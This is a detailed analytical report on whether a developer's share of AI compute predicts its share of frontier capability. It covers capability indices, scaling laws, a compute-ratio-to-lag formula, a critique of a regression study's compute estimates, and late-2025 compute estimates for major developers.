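# Whether compute share predicts share of frontier AI capability

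## What would it mean for compute share to predict capability?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run AI systems. It comes from specialised chips in large data centres, and the most capable models need a great deal of it. One idea for keeping AI out of the control of a single company or country is to cap the share of total compute that any actor may hold. Chips suit such a rule because inspectors can count them, which they can't do with capability. The idea assumes that whoever holds more compute builds more capable models.

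Concern that a few firms control AI compute dates back several years. AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) described a supply chain in which one or a few firms monopolise key points. In December 2025 Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned that three companies control two-thirds of AI compute (Broadband Breakfast, *Brookings Panelists*, 2025). The assumption that compute share predicts capability appears in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, which says the industry's "bigger-is-better" paradigm helps give incumbent technology companies a clear advantage in producing AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, 2024) treated compute more broadly as a means of governing AI, and discussed the risk that using it this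 way would centralise power.

Related proposals restrict things other than compute share. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests, among other measures, barring chip designers from investing in AI developers. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to slow the whole field by restricting the compute that AI companies use to improve their models. A limit on compute shares is instead supposed to keep actors close to one another, so it depends on knowing how far ahead an advantage in compute puts a developer.

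### Counting compute

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one finished model.

Training has two main stages. Pretraining adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the chief science officer of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains that this second stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Training compute includes the compute used in both stages.

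Compute share measures a developer's portion of computing capacity, whereas training compute is a total that builds up over time. A developer with a quarter as many chips as a rival can reach the same total FLOP by running them four times as long, although it finishes later.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. *AI Chip Sales*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

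On this measure OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Around the same time, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative world capacity at more than 15 million, which gives OpenAI a share of roughly 11%. That share is small for a leading developer because the total includes all AI compute, most of which probably does not go to frontier AI, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues. OpenAI's share of the compute used by frontier developers must be much larger. Developers also rent much of their compute from cloud companies rather than owning it, which further complicates the count. For these reasons, OpenAI's 11% does not necessarily contradict Wheeler's two-thirds.

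A developer divides its compute among final training runs for models it will release, research (including experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models), and serving users. Outsiders seldom see the split, which is one reason Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which capabilities research normally takes 66% of a company's compute, but 20% under an agreement to slow down. The company's total compute, and hence its compute share, could be the same in both cases.

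### Why capability has no share

Compute has a total, so an actor can hold a fraction of it. Suppose one developer's model answers 60% of the questions on a test and a rival's answers 40%. The scores add up to 100% only by coincidence. They are not shares of a common total, because a third model could also answer 60% without lowering either of them.

Many weak models are not equivalent to one strong model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, explains that solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems is not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. Debugging a complicated system is a single long task, because each repair exposes the next fault. A developer that runs twice as many copies of its model solves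 twice as many one-hour problems, but may be no nearer to completing the long task.

Revenue and users do have totals, and a market share is a perfectly good number. It measures sales.

Combining many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score does not produce values that can be added to calculate shares. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI says draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and warns that the absolute values mean nothing on their own. On those figures, GPT-5 would have 54% of the pair's combined "capability". If 100 were subtracted from every score, it would have 62.5%. The data favour neither figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the statistical framework behind the index, notes that the model fits equally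 well after any constant shift. Nobody can regulate or predict a share calculated this way, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of zero.

### What can stand in for it

Four measures are usable: rank, ECI points, task time horizon and capability lag.

Rank shows only which model is better, but it is a fairly robust measure because benchmarks mostly put models in a similar order. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical orderings, and the median was still 0.68 between benchmarks from different fields. The differences follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their general score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. People and models differ even more. Most people score almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles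 and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, and *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single score with four for that reason.

ECI points add a sense of distance. In the underlying framework, a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = σ(α(C − D))

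Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steeply the score climbs. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the sets of models tested on different benchmarks overlap, the fit can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if nobody gave them the same test. The distances between models on this scale have some meaning, though how much is open to dispute. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) compares ECI to IQ. Modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals, and a step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as one from 85 to 100. Lewis accepts that benchmarks can put models in order but doubts that they can show how many times better one is than another.

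The time horizon expresses this distance in a more tangible unit, the time a task takes human experts. METR times experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve to predict how often a model succeeds at tasks of each length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is one half. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of as much as 27 hours by November 2026, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. Here too, equal steps on the scale are not equally difficult. Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for a model hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes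 to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Capability lag is the number of months after the leader that another developer reaches the same score. It is probably the most useful of the four for the question of dominance. It has a natural unit, and when an analyst can observe it directly, it avoids most of Lewis's objection. Stretching or compressing the scale doesn't change the date on which a follower reached the leader's old score, as long as the scale still ranks models in the right order.

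Often the follower has not caught up yet, so its lag has to be estimated by dividing the gap in scores by the frontier's yearly gain. Ho and colleagues did this in late 2025, when the frontier was advancing by about 0.55 units a year on their raw scale and the ten best models, from several developers, lay within about 0.2 units of each other. That is a spread of four to five months.

Measuring capability gaps in months also has a flaw, because the pace of progress changes. The best ECI score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A six-month lag today may therefore mean as large a difference in capability as a one-year lag did before April 2024.

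### The scaling law and effective compute

The link between compute and capability has a characteristic shape. Each multiplication of training compute by the same factor adds roughly the same step in capability. In the notation of Ho and colleagues,

C = k · ln(F) + b

where C is capability, F is training compute in FLOP, k is the size of the step and b reflects the quality of the developer's methods. Researchers call a regularity of this kind a scaling law.

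Estimating k requires models that differ in compute and little else. Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four models built to the same recipe, and found an average k of 0.168. At that value, doubling compute adds about 0.12 units, and a tenfold increase adds about 0.39, or roughly eight months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP adds as much as going from 10^24 to 10^25 did, but uses ten times as much compute. The estimates varied considerably between generations, with a k of 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, and twelve models from one company are weak evidence for a law that applies to all developers.

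Earlier scaling laws tied compute to pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before further training. Loss follows compute more smoothly than test scores do, but it leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a distinctly lower (better) loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Because a developer could lead in pretraining but trail in capability, comparing developers requires testing their finished models and including reinforcement learning in their compute.

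Better methods let a developer reach a given capability with less training compute. The standard measure for combining gains from methods and hardware is effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. If a new technique reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, a run of 10^25 FLOP that uses it has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. On a graph of capability against compute, the technique shifts the whole line to the left.

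The definition gives a single value for the efficiency gain only if the shift is the same at every scale. Some improvements may help large runs more than small ones, which changes the line's slope as well as its position. The gain then depends on how much compute the developer has.

### From a compute ratio to a lag

With effective compute in hand, an advantage in chips translates into months. Take two developers who use the same methods, and let the leader train with R times as much compute as the follower. Each year both multiply their effective compute by the same factor, G. If the follower now has effective compute E, the leader has R × E. After t years the follower has E × G^t. It reaches the leader's present position when G^t equals R, and taking logarithms gives

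lag in years = ln(R) / ln(G)

This is original arithmetic, not a published finding. The slope k cancels out, so the answer does not depend on how much capability a doubling of compute adds or which index measures it.

Suppose that each year, training compute at the frontier grows fourfold and methods become three times as efficient, so G is 12. If one developer has 40% of the compute and another has 10%, R is 4 and the smaller developer's lag is ln(4) / ln(12) = 0.56 years, or about 6.7 months. If R is 10, the lag is about 11 months.

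The threefold figure for efficiency is a cautious round number. Epoch AI offers a best guess of ten and a range from two to fifty. With compute still growing fourfold, the choice matters less than one might fear:

| Compute ratio (R) | Lag if efficiency doubles yearly (G = 8) | Lag if it triples (G = 12) | Lag if it grows tenfold (G = 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 months | 3.3 months | 2.3 months |
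| 4 | 8.0 months | 6.7 months | 4.5 months |
| 10 | 13.3 months | 11.1 months | 7.5 months |
| 100 | 26.6 months | 22.2 months | 15.0 months |

A large advantage in compute gives a modest lead in time. Going from twice a rival's compute to a hundred times as much is an enormous undertaking, but in the middle column it lengthens the lead by only about a year and a half. As long as R stays at 4, the lead stays at 6.7 months.

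The results of Ho and colleagues allow a rough check. Dividing the frontier's yearly gain of 0.55 by their k of 0.168 gives the logarithm of G, so G is about 26. The lags then shrink to about 5 months for R = 4 and 8 months for R = 10, the same order of magnitude as before. Ho and colleagues also find a spread of between four and five months among the ten best models, which corresponds to a ratio of about 2.5 in effective compute at G = 12.

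The formula uses only the ratio of two developers' shares. Shares of 40% and 10% give the same lag as shares of 4% and 1%, so the awkward choice of denominator doesn't affect the result. But a single developer's share predicts nothing unless its rivals' shares are also known. A company with 20% of the compute may face four rivals with 20% each, or eighty with 1% each. In the second case, R is 20 and the lag exceeds 14 months.

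### What the formula takes for granted

The first assumption is that an advantage in total compute carries over fully to training, but developers may use different fractions of their compute for the final run. If a developer with 40% of all compute uses a tenth of it for the final run, and one with 10% uses three-tenths, they train with 4% and 3% of the total. The smaller developer's lag is then 1.4 months, compared with 6.7 months if both used the same fraction. Training runs must also last equally long, because total FLOP depends on duration as well as capacity.

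Assuming equal methods is an even stronger assumption. When methods differ, R has to be the ratio of effective compute, and a follower whose methods are four times as efficient as the leader's cancels a fourfold disadvantage in compute. If efficiency triples each year, the follower's methods would have to be about 15 months ahead of the leader's. The formula can therefore account for talent and ideas, but the lead in methods needed to offset a big gap in compute is large, though not absurd.

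The lag also depends on the steady growth of G. The fourfold figure for compute fits the growth of OpenAI's chip fleet, which Epoch AI puts at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million a year after that. But a larger fleet doesn't necessarily mean larger training runs, and Epoch AI notes a recent year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. World supply has also grown more slowly than OpenAI's fleet. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a rule froze everyone's share, each developer's compute could grow only as fast as the world's. At 2.5-fold growth, the lag for R = 4 lengthens to a little over 8 months.

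Progress may also be accelerating, with AI doing part of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate deserves some caution, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the rate did double for everyone, the follower would cross the same capability gap in half the time, so the lag would fall from 6.7 months to 3.3. If only the leader sped up, R would no longer stay constant, and the lead would widen every year.

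The formula also assumes that one scaling law holds for all developers and at all scales, that followers learn nothing from the leader's finished models, and that all developers' models use the same amount of compute to answer a question. The evidence in later sections shows that several of these assumptions hold only partly.

### Three claims about compute

The claim that compute determines capability may mean that growth in compute explains progress over time, that differences in compute explain who leads now, or that limiting compute would limit the lead. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

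The claim about progress concerns the whole field from year to year, and it could be true even if compute did not predict how developers rank. If ten developers had identical fleets, all growing fourfold a year, compute might drive every advance they made. But R would be 1 for each pair, so their order would depend on methods, data and luck.

The claim about who leads should be tested by comparing developers at a single date. Even a close match between compute and rank would not show which causes the other. A company with an excellent model attracts customers and investors and can spend their money on chips, so capability may lead to more compute as well as result from it.

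The case for a cap on compute share depends on the claim about limits, which is the hardest to establish because it predicts how developers would behave under a rule that does not yet exist. A cap has an effect only if it is set below the leader's current share, and such a cap gives the leader a reason to work harder on efficiency, which may weaken the relationship that justified the rule. Even a short lead is decisive if rivals can neither offset it nor close it before its holder uses it to put them at a lasting disadvantage. Whether 6.7 months is long enough for that depends on what the leader's model can do in the meantime, which cannot be determined from the ratio of chips alone. Lewis remarks that for some abilities, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative.

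## How much of the difference between models does training compute explain?

In a sample of several hundred language models, training compute explains about a third of the variation in test scores, and a little under half among models from major developers. These figures come from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), probably the most thorough statistical test of the question. The paper also attributes 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but that figure measures something different and depends on a doubtful estimate of the compute used for one model.

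### The regression

Mertens and colleagues gathered scores for 809 models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. The test was MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. Most of the models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). To calculate training compute, the researchers multiplied a model's number of parameters by the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in its training data, and then by six, which is a standard approximation. They fitted this equation:

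ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses, and c is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 0 at a score of 50%. β₀ is a constant, and β is the gain from ten times the compute. The period effect δ has one value for each of three periods and represents progress shared by the whole field. The company effect ν represents a developer's lasting advantages, such as better data or engineering (the "secret sauce" of the title). The model effect ε covers everything else, including specialisation, luck and errors in the data. The equation is the scaling law from the previous section, with the quality of the developer's methods split into these three effects.

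The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute raises a model's log-odds by 0.79, which takes a score of 50% to about 69%. Doubling compute raises the log-odds by 0.24 and takes a score of 50% to about 56%. The same increases in compute add fewer points near the ceiling, where a tenfold increase takes a score of 90% to about 95%.

The slope is much lower than in the full sample, 0.47, for the 61 larger models from major developers, which matter most for a cap on compute. For these models, ten times the compute raises a 50% score to only about 61%. Their coefficients also imply that shared progress between the first and last periods had the same effect as increasing compute about 50-fold, compared with the 7.5-fold increase Mertens and colleagues found for the full sample. Sixty-one models are too few to establish either the slope or the 50-fold figure, but the full sample's slope may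 not apply at the frontier.

### Two different percentages

Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition to divide the variation in scores among the factors. It adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and credits each one with its average improvement in fit.

| Part of the variation in scores | All 809 models | 122 models from major developers |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 32% | 45% |
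| Company effects | 18% | 14% |
| Shared progress | 3% | 5% |
| Individual models (unexplained) | 47% | 36% |

Compute leaves a large part of the difference in scores unexplained, partly because 770 models on the leaderboard derive from only 211 base models. Where a derivative's own data were missing, the researchers gave it its parent's token count. The regression therefore contains many models with the same compute but different scores, and compute cannot explain those differences.

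The 80–90% figure comes from dividing a single top model's performance among the terms. The top scorer was Meta's Llama 2 70B in the first period, with 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the last, with 84.6%. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two models. Compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company effects 0.3, while the model effect subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently for an OpenAI model than Llama 2 70B did for a Meta model.

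The 80–90% figure therefore describes progress over time, not who leads at a given date. The top model's compute grew about 5,000-fold in the sample, so compute would account for most of the rise in capability unless the slope of capability against compute was tiny.

### The trouble with GPT-4.5

The 5,000-fold growth figure is itself doubtful because its starting point is too low. It starts from Llama 2 70B, which was the best model in the sample but not in the world. OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier, with about 26 times as much training compute if Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 is right.

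Mertens and colleagues also put GPT-4.5's training compute too high, at 10^27.6 FLOP, or 4 × 10^27. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10^25, about one-sixtieth as much. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the company trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, the run used between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. At that rate, a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would have taken 100,000 H100s more than three years. It would also be eight times the size of xAI's Grok 4 run, the largest Epoch AI knows of.

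Using these alternatives in the decomposition changes the result a good deal. The table shows the share of the rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 that compute would explain, using the slope from the full sample and the slope from the larger models. These calculations are new and do not come from the study.

| Estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute | Part due to compute, slope 0.79 | Part due to compute, slope 0.47 |
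|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP (Mertens and colleagues) | 115% | 68% |
| 1.2–5.6 × 10^26 FLOP (from chips and duration) | 68–89% | 40–52% |
| 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP (Epoch AI's list) | 59% | 35% |

A figure above 100% means the other factors together lowered the score. The right-hand column may understate compute's contribution, since overestimates for the largest models would flatten the slope. Compute is still the largest single contributor in most of the table. The middle row at the higher slope supports the claim that compute explains most of the progress, but not the claim, implied by the study's own figures, that it explains all of it.

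The estimate came from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that supplied sizes for 16 models whose developers keep them secret. Its author, Alan D. Thompson (2026), who is not the study's co-author, says he works from prices, chip supplies, rumours, private contacts and jumps in benchmark scores. He names MMLU-Pro as one of those benchmarks, so the regression may partly be predicting MMLU-Pro scores from compute figures inferred from those same scores. Some of his estimates have been right, such as the 3 trillion parameters he gave for xAI's Grok-3 months before the company disclosed the same number. But he says an estimate of 2 trillion really means roughly 1 to 3 trillion, and estimating compute also requires a guess about training data.

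Another error affects the many recent models that are mixtures of experts. These models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and their training compute depends on that active fraction. The study lists the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the formula yields with all 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Using only the 37 billion active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, eighteen times less. Overcounting compute makes a developer look less efficient, which may partly explain why DeepSeek's estimated efficiency is only 2.3 times that of small developers, while Microsoft's is 60 times.

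Mertens and colleagues knew the estimates were weak and repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect figures. Compute was still the main source of growth in the top scores. This is reassuring about open-weight models, whose size and training data are mostly public, but it provides little evidence about the closed models at the frontier, because the rerun leaves most of them out.

### Efficiency between and within developers

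The formula 10^(ν/β) converts a company effect into a multiple of compute. By this measure, some developers are up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others. Nvidia and Microsoft rank highest, and small developers are the baseline. The gap is mostly among small models. Nvidia's Minitron 4B, for instance, scored above 15% with 10^21.4 FLOP of training compute, about a fiftieth of the compute used for the first model from a major developer to reach that score. But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by shrinking a larger model it had already trained, and the FLOP count appears to omit the larger model's training compute.

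The study's estimates for the companies that compete at the frontier are very imprecise. OpenAI's coefficient implies that it is about 10 times as efficient as a small developer, but given the standard error, it could be anywhere from a fifth as efficient to more than 500 times as efficient. The ranges for Anthropic and xAI are similarly wide. Some developers certainly have an efficiency advantage of their own ("secret sauce"), but these data can't show whether one leading developer has a larger advantage than another.

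Models from the same company also differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. After controlling for compute, time period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets as much from one unit of compute as a model at the 10th percentile gets from 41. Some of this gap comes from errors in the compute figures, and some comes from specialisation, since a model adapted for conversation may do badly on an academic test. The rest is presumably because training is unpredictable, even for an experienced company.

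Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead in AI without superior access to compute. That seems right for large gaps in compute. The study's slope implies that a developer with a hundredth of a rival's compute would score 17% on a test where the rival scores 50%. To catch up, the developer would need methods a hundred times as efficient as the rival's, which is more than either of the spreads above. Compute sorts developers into tiers fairly well, but the leading developers usually belong to the same tier.

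### Rivals at a single date

In mid-2024, the leading models of six developers had similar training compute. Epoch AI's estimates range from 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to 3.8 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with Mistral Large 2, Grok-2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in between. The largest estimate is 2.4 times the smallest, whereas training compute at the 95th percentile of the Mertens sample is 1,321 times that at the 5th.

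At a slope of 0.79, a 2.4-fold difference in compute corresponds to the difference between scores of 50% and 57%, while the 41-fold gap in efficiency corresponds to the difference between 50% and 78%. If efficiency varied that much at the frontier, compute would explain only about 5% of the variation among the six models. Efficiency probably varies less among leading developers, but even if the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles were only fivefold, compute would explain about a fifth of the variation.

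Rivals can also differ widely in training compute. By early 2025, on the same estimates, Grok-3 had used about 14 times as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, enough at the study's slope to account for the difference between 50% and 71%. But the developers with the biggest runs did not always have the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that compute in the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year, yet most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute.

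Outside estimates of training compute are least useful for comparing models that used similar amounts. Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores when a developer discloses too little. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that size hardly matters in a sample that spans a thousandfold range, but it is nearly as large as the entire range among the six models of mid-2024. Random errors flatten a regression line because they spread the models out along the compute axis without changing their scores. With independent errors of this size, a regression on the six would recover only about a tenth of the true slope.

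Inferring compute from scores also causes the opposite problem, because a model that does well gets a high compute estimate. A regression on those estimates then finds that compute predicts performance whether or not it does. The estimates for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all came from this method. It may also have made the six models look more alike than they were. It is not always known whether such estimates are too high or too low, though Anthropic has said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind its models (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

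### Other tests and later models

MMLU-Pro mainly rewards knowledge and short chains of reasoning. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on difficult mathematics problems, compute accounted for 73% of the top model's performance by the end of the period, a little less than at the start, and the gap in efficiency between a developer's models widened from 41-fold to 186-fold. Similarly, Denain (2025) found in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that ten times the compute was associated with about 12 more percentage points on a graduate-level science test and 17 more in mathematics, but the mathematics scores were much more scattered. Developers can apparently improve mathematical ability through targeted training, which weakens the link with total compute.

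A bigger limitation is that the sample ended when reasoning models were still new. These models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, are now the usual kind of frontier model. Mertens and colleagues left out ten of them because no data existed on the compute they use while answering. Including those ten made frontier progress look less dependent on scale, though compute was still the main driver.

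OpenAI's early reasoning models improved more than the old slope between compute and capability would predict. According to oaoage, GPT-4o and o1 had practically the same pretraining loss, and o3's was only slightly lower, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Reinforcement learning needed little compute at first; Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. At the slope Mertens and colleagues found, 10% more compute would raise a 50% score to about 51%.

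GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but did better on many useful tasks. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques had cut the pretraining needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. It also says that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since the company's yearly spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. Regressions that count only the final training run leave out experiments, so total development compute may matter more than they suggest.

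Nobody appears to have repeated the Mertens regression on the Epoch Capabilities Index with recent closed models included. The index would suit this because Ho and colleagues built its statistical framework without information about compute or dates, so a correlation with compute would not be built into the scores. The obstacle is compute data, which are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, according to a comment in Epoch AI's announcement thread.

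The nearest substitute is a forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, which matched METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's compute estimates. It found that a tenfold increase in compute went with tasks about five times as long. Newer models tend to have better methods as well as more compute, so the fit attributes some of the gains from methods to compute. It still underpredicts recent progress. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the fit predicts that horizons triple each year, while METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months implies a tenfold annual increase.

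Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models and found that pretraining loss on a fixed sample of the company's code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. More chips alone could hardly explain the change. If loss falls in proportion to the logarithm of compute, and compute had been growing fivefold a year, a decline seven times as fast would require compute to grow nearly 80,000-fold a year. The new rate is based on less than a year of models from one company, and a jump in the size of training runs could explain part of it.

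## Do the companies with the most compute have the best models?

Compute only roughly predicts which companies have the best models. The best public model in November 2026 came from Anthropic, which had about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. Still, the three developers that used the most compute also made the top three models. Chip ownership is a much worse predictor, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips.

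### The companies compared

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers use for research, training and serving users, whoever owns the chips. The table lists those estimates with each developer's best public model. The ECI scores come from two issues of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026; Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The ranks come from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked developers in early September, and its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives the top three models on 18 November. For Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX), the table names their highest-scoring models in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work.

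| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% range) | Growth during 2025 | Whose chips | Best public model and standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 (1.3–2.2) | 4.5× | Rents nearly all, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave (2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra, 2nd (Nov 2026); GPT-6 Astra had ECI 169 (Oct 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 (1.0–2.5) | 3.8× | Google's own; Google also rents chips to Anthropic (2025) | Gemini 4 Neon, 3rd (Nov 2026); Gemini 4 Argon had ECI 166 (Oct 2026) |
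| Anthropic | 1.2 (0.8–1.7) | 5.7× | Rents nearly all, mainly from Amazon and Google (2025), and from SpaceX since May 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 1st, ECI 174 (Nov 2026) |
| Meta | 1.0 (0.6–1.6) | 4.0× | Mostly its own (2025) | Muse Wonder 1.0 (autumn 2026); developer ranked 3rd (Sept 2026) |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 (0.6–0.8) | 3.1× | Mostly SpaceX's own; SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic (from May 2026) and Google (from Oct 2026) | Grok 4.7 (autumn 2026); developer ranked 4th (Sept 2026) |
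| Microsoft | Own use unknown; with Amazon and Oracle, owned about 7 (end of 2025) | Unknown | Its own; rents chips to OpenAI (2026) | Outside the top seven developers (Sept 2026) |
| Amazon | Own use unknown; see Microsoft | Unknown | Its own; rents chips to Anthropic (2026) | Outside the top seven developers (Sept 2026) |

The figure of 7 million H100-equivalents for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle combined comes from subtraction. Epoch AI estimates that those three, Google and Meta together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025. Google held about 25%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and Meta about 10%. That leaves the other three with about 36% of a world total of roughly 20 million. How much of this Microsoft and Amazon use for their own frontier models is unknown, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*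 (2026) doesn't estimate it.

Google and Meta also have far more chips than their AI developers use. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, but about half of its working AI compute served its cloud business, which includes outside customers. Meta owned 2.3 million, more than OpenAI rented, but Epoch AI estimates that about half of Meta's working chips ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements. A ranking by chip ownership would put the makers of the two best models at the bottom.

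Rented compute can also move quickly from one company to another. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. A second deal gives Google a similar amount from October. Together the deals cover at least 40% of SpaceX's mid-2026 compute. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), the Anthropic agreements had grown by November to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can end them on 90 days' notice from early 2027. These chips would count against SpaceX under a cap on ownership, but against Anthropic and Google under a cap on use.

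Some of the estimates are uncertain. Google DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI, since their ranges overlap almost entirely. Anthropic's figure relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and OpenAI had 1.9. OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small, but what is known about Anthropic's data centres fits the estimate.

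### How Anthropic caught up with OpenAI

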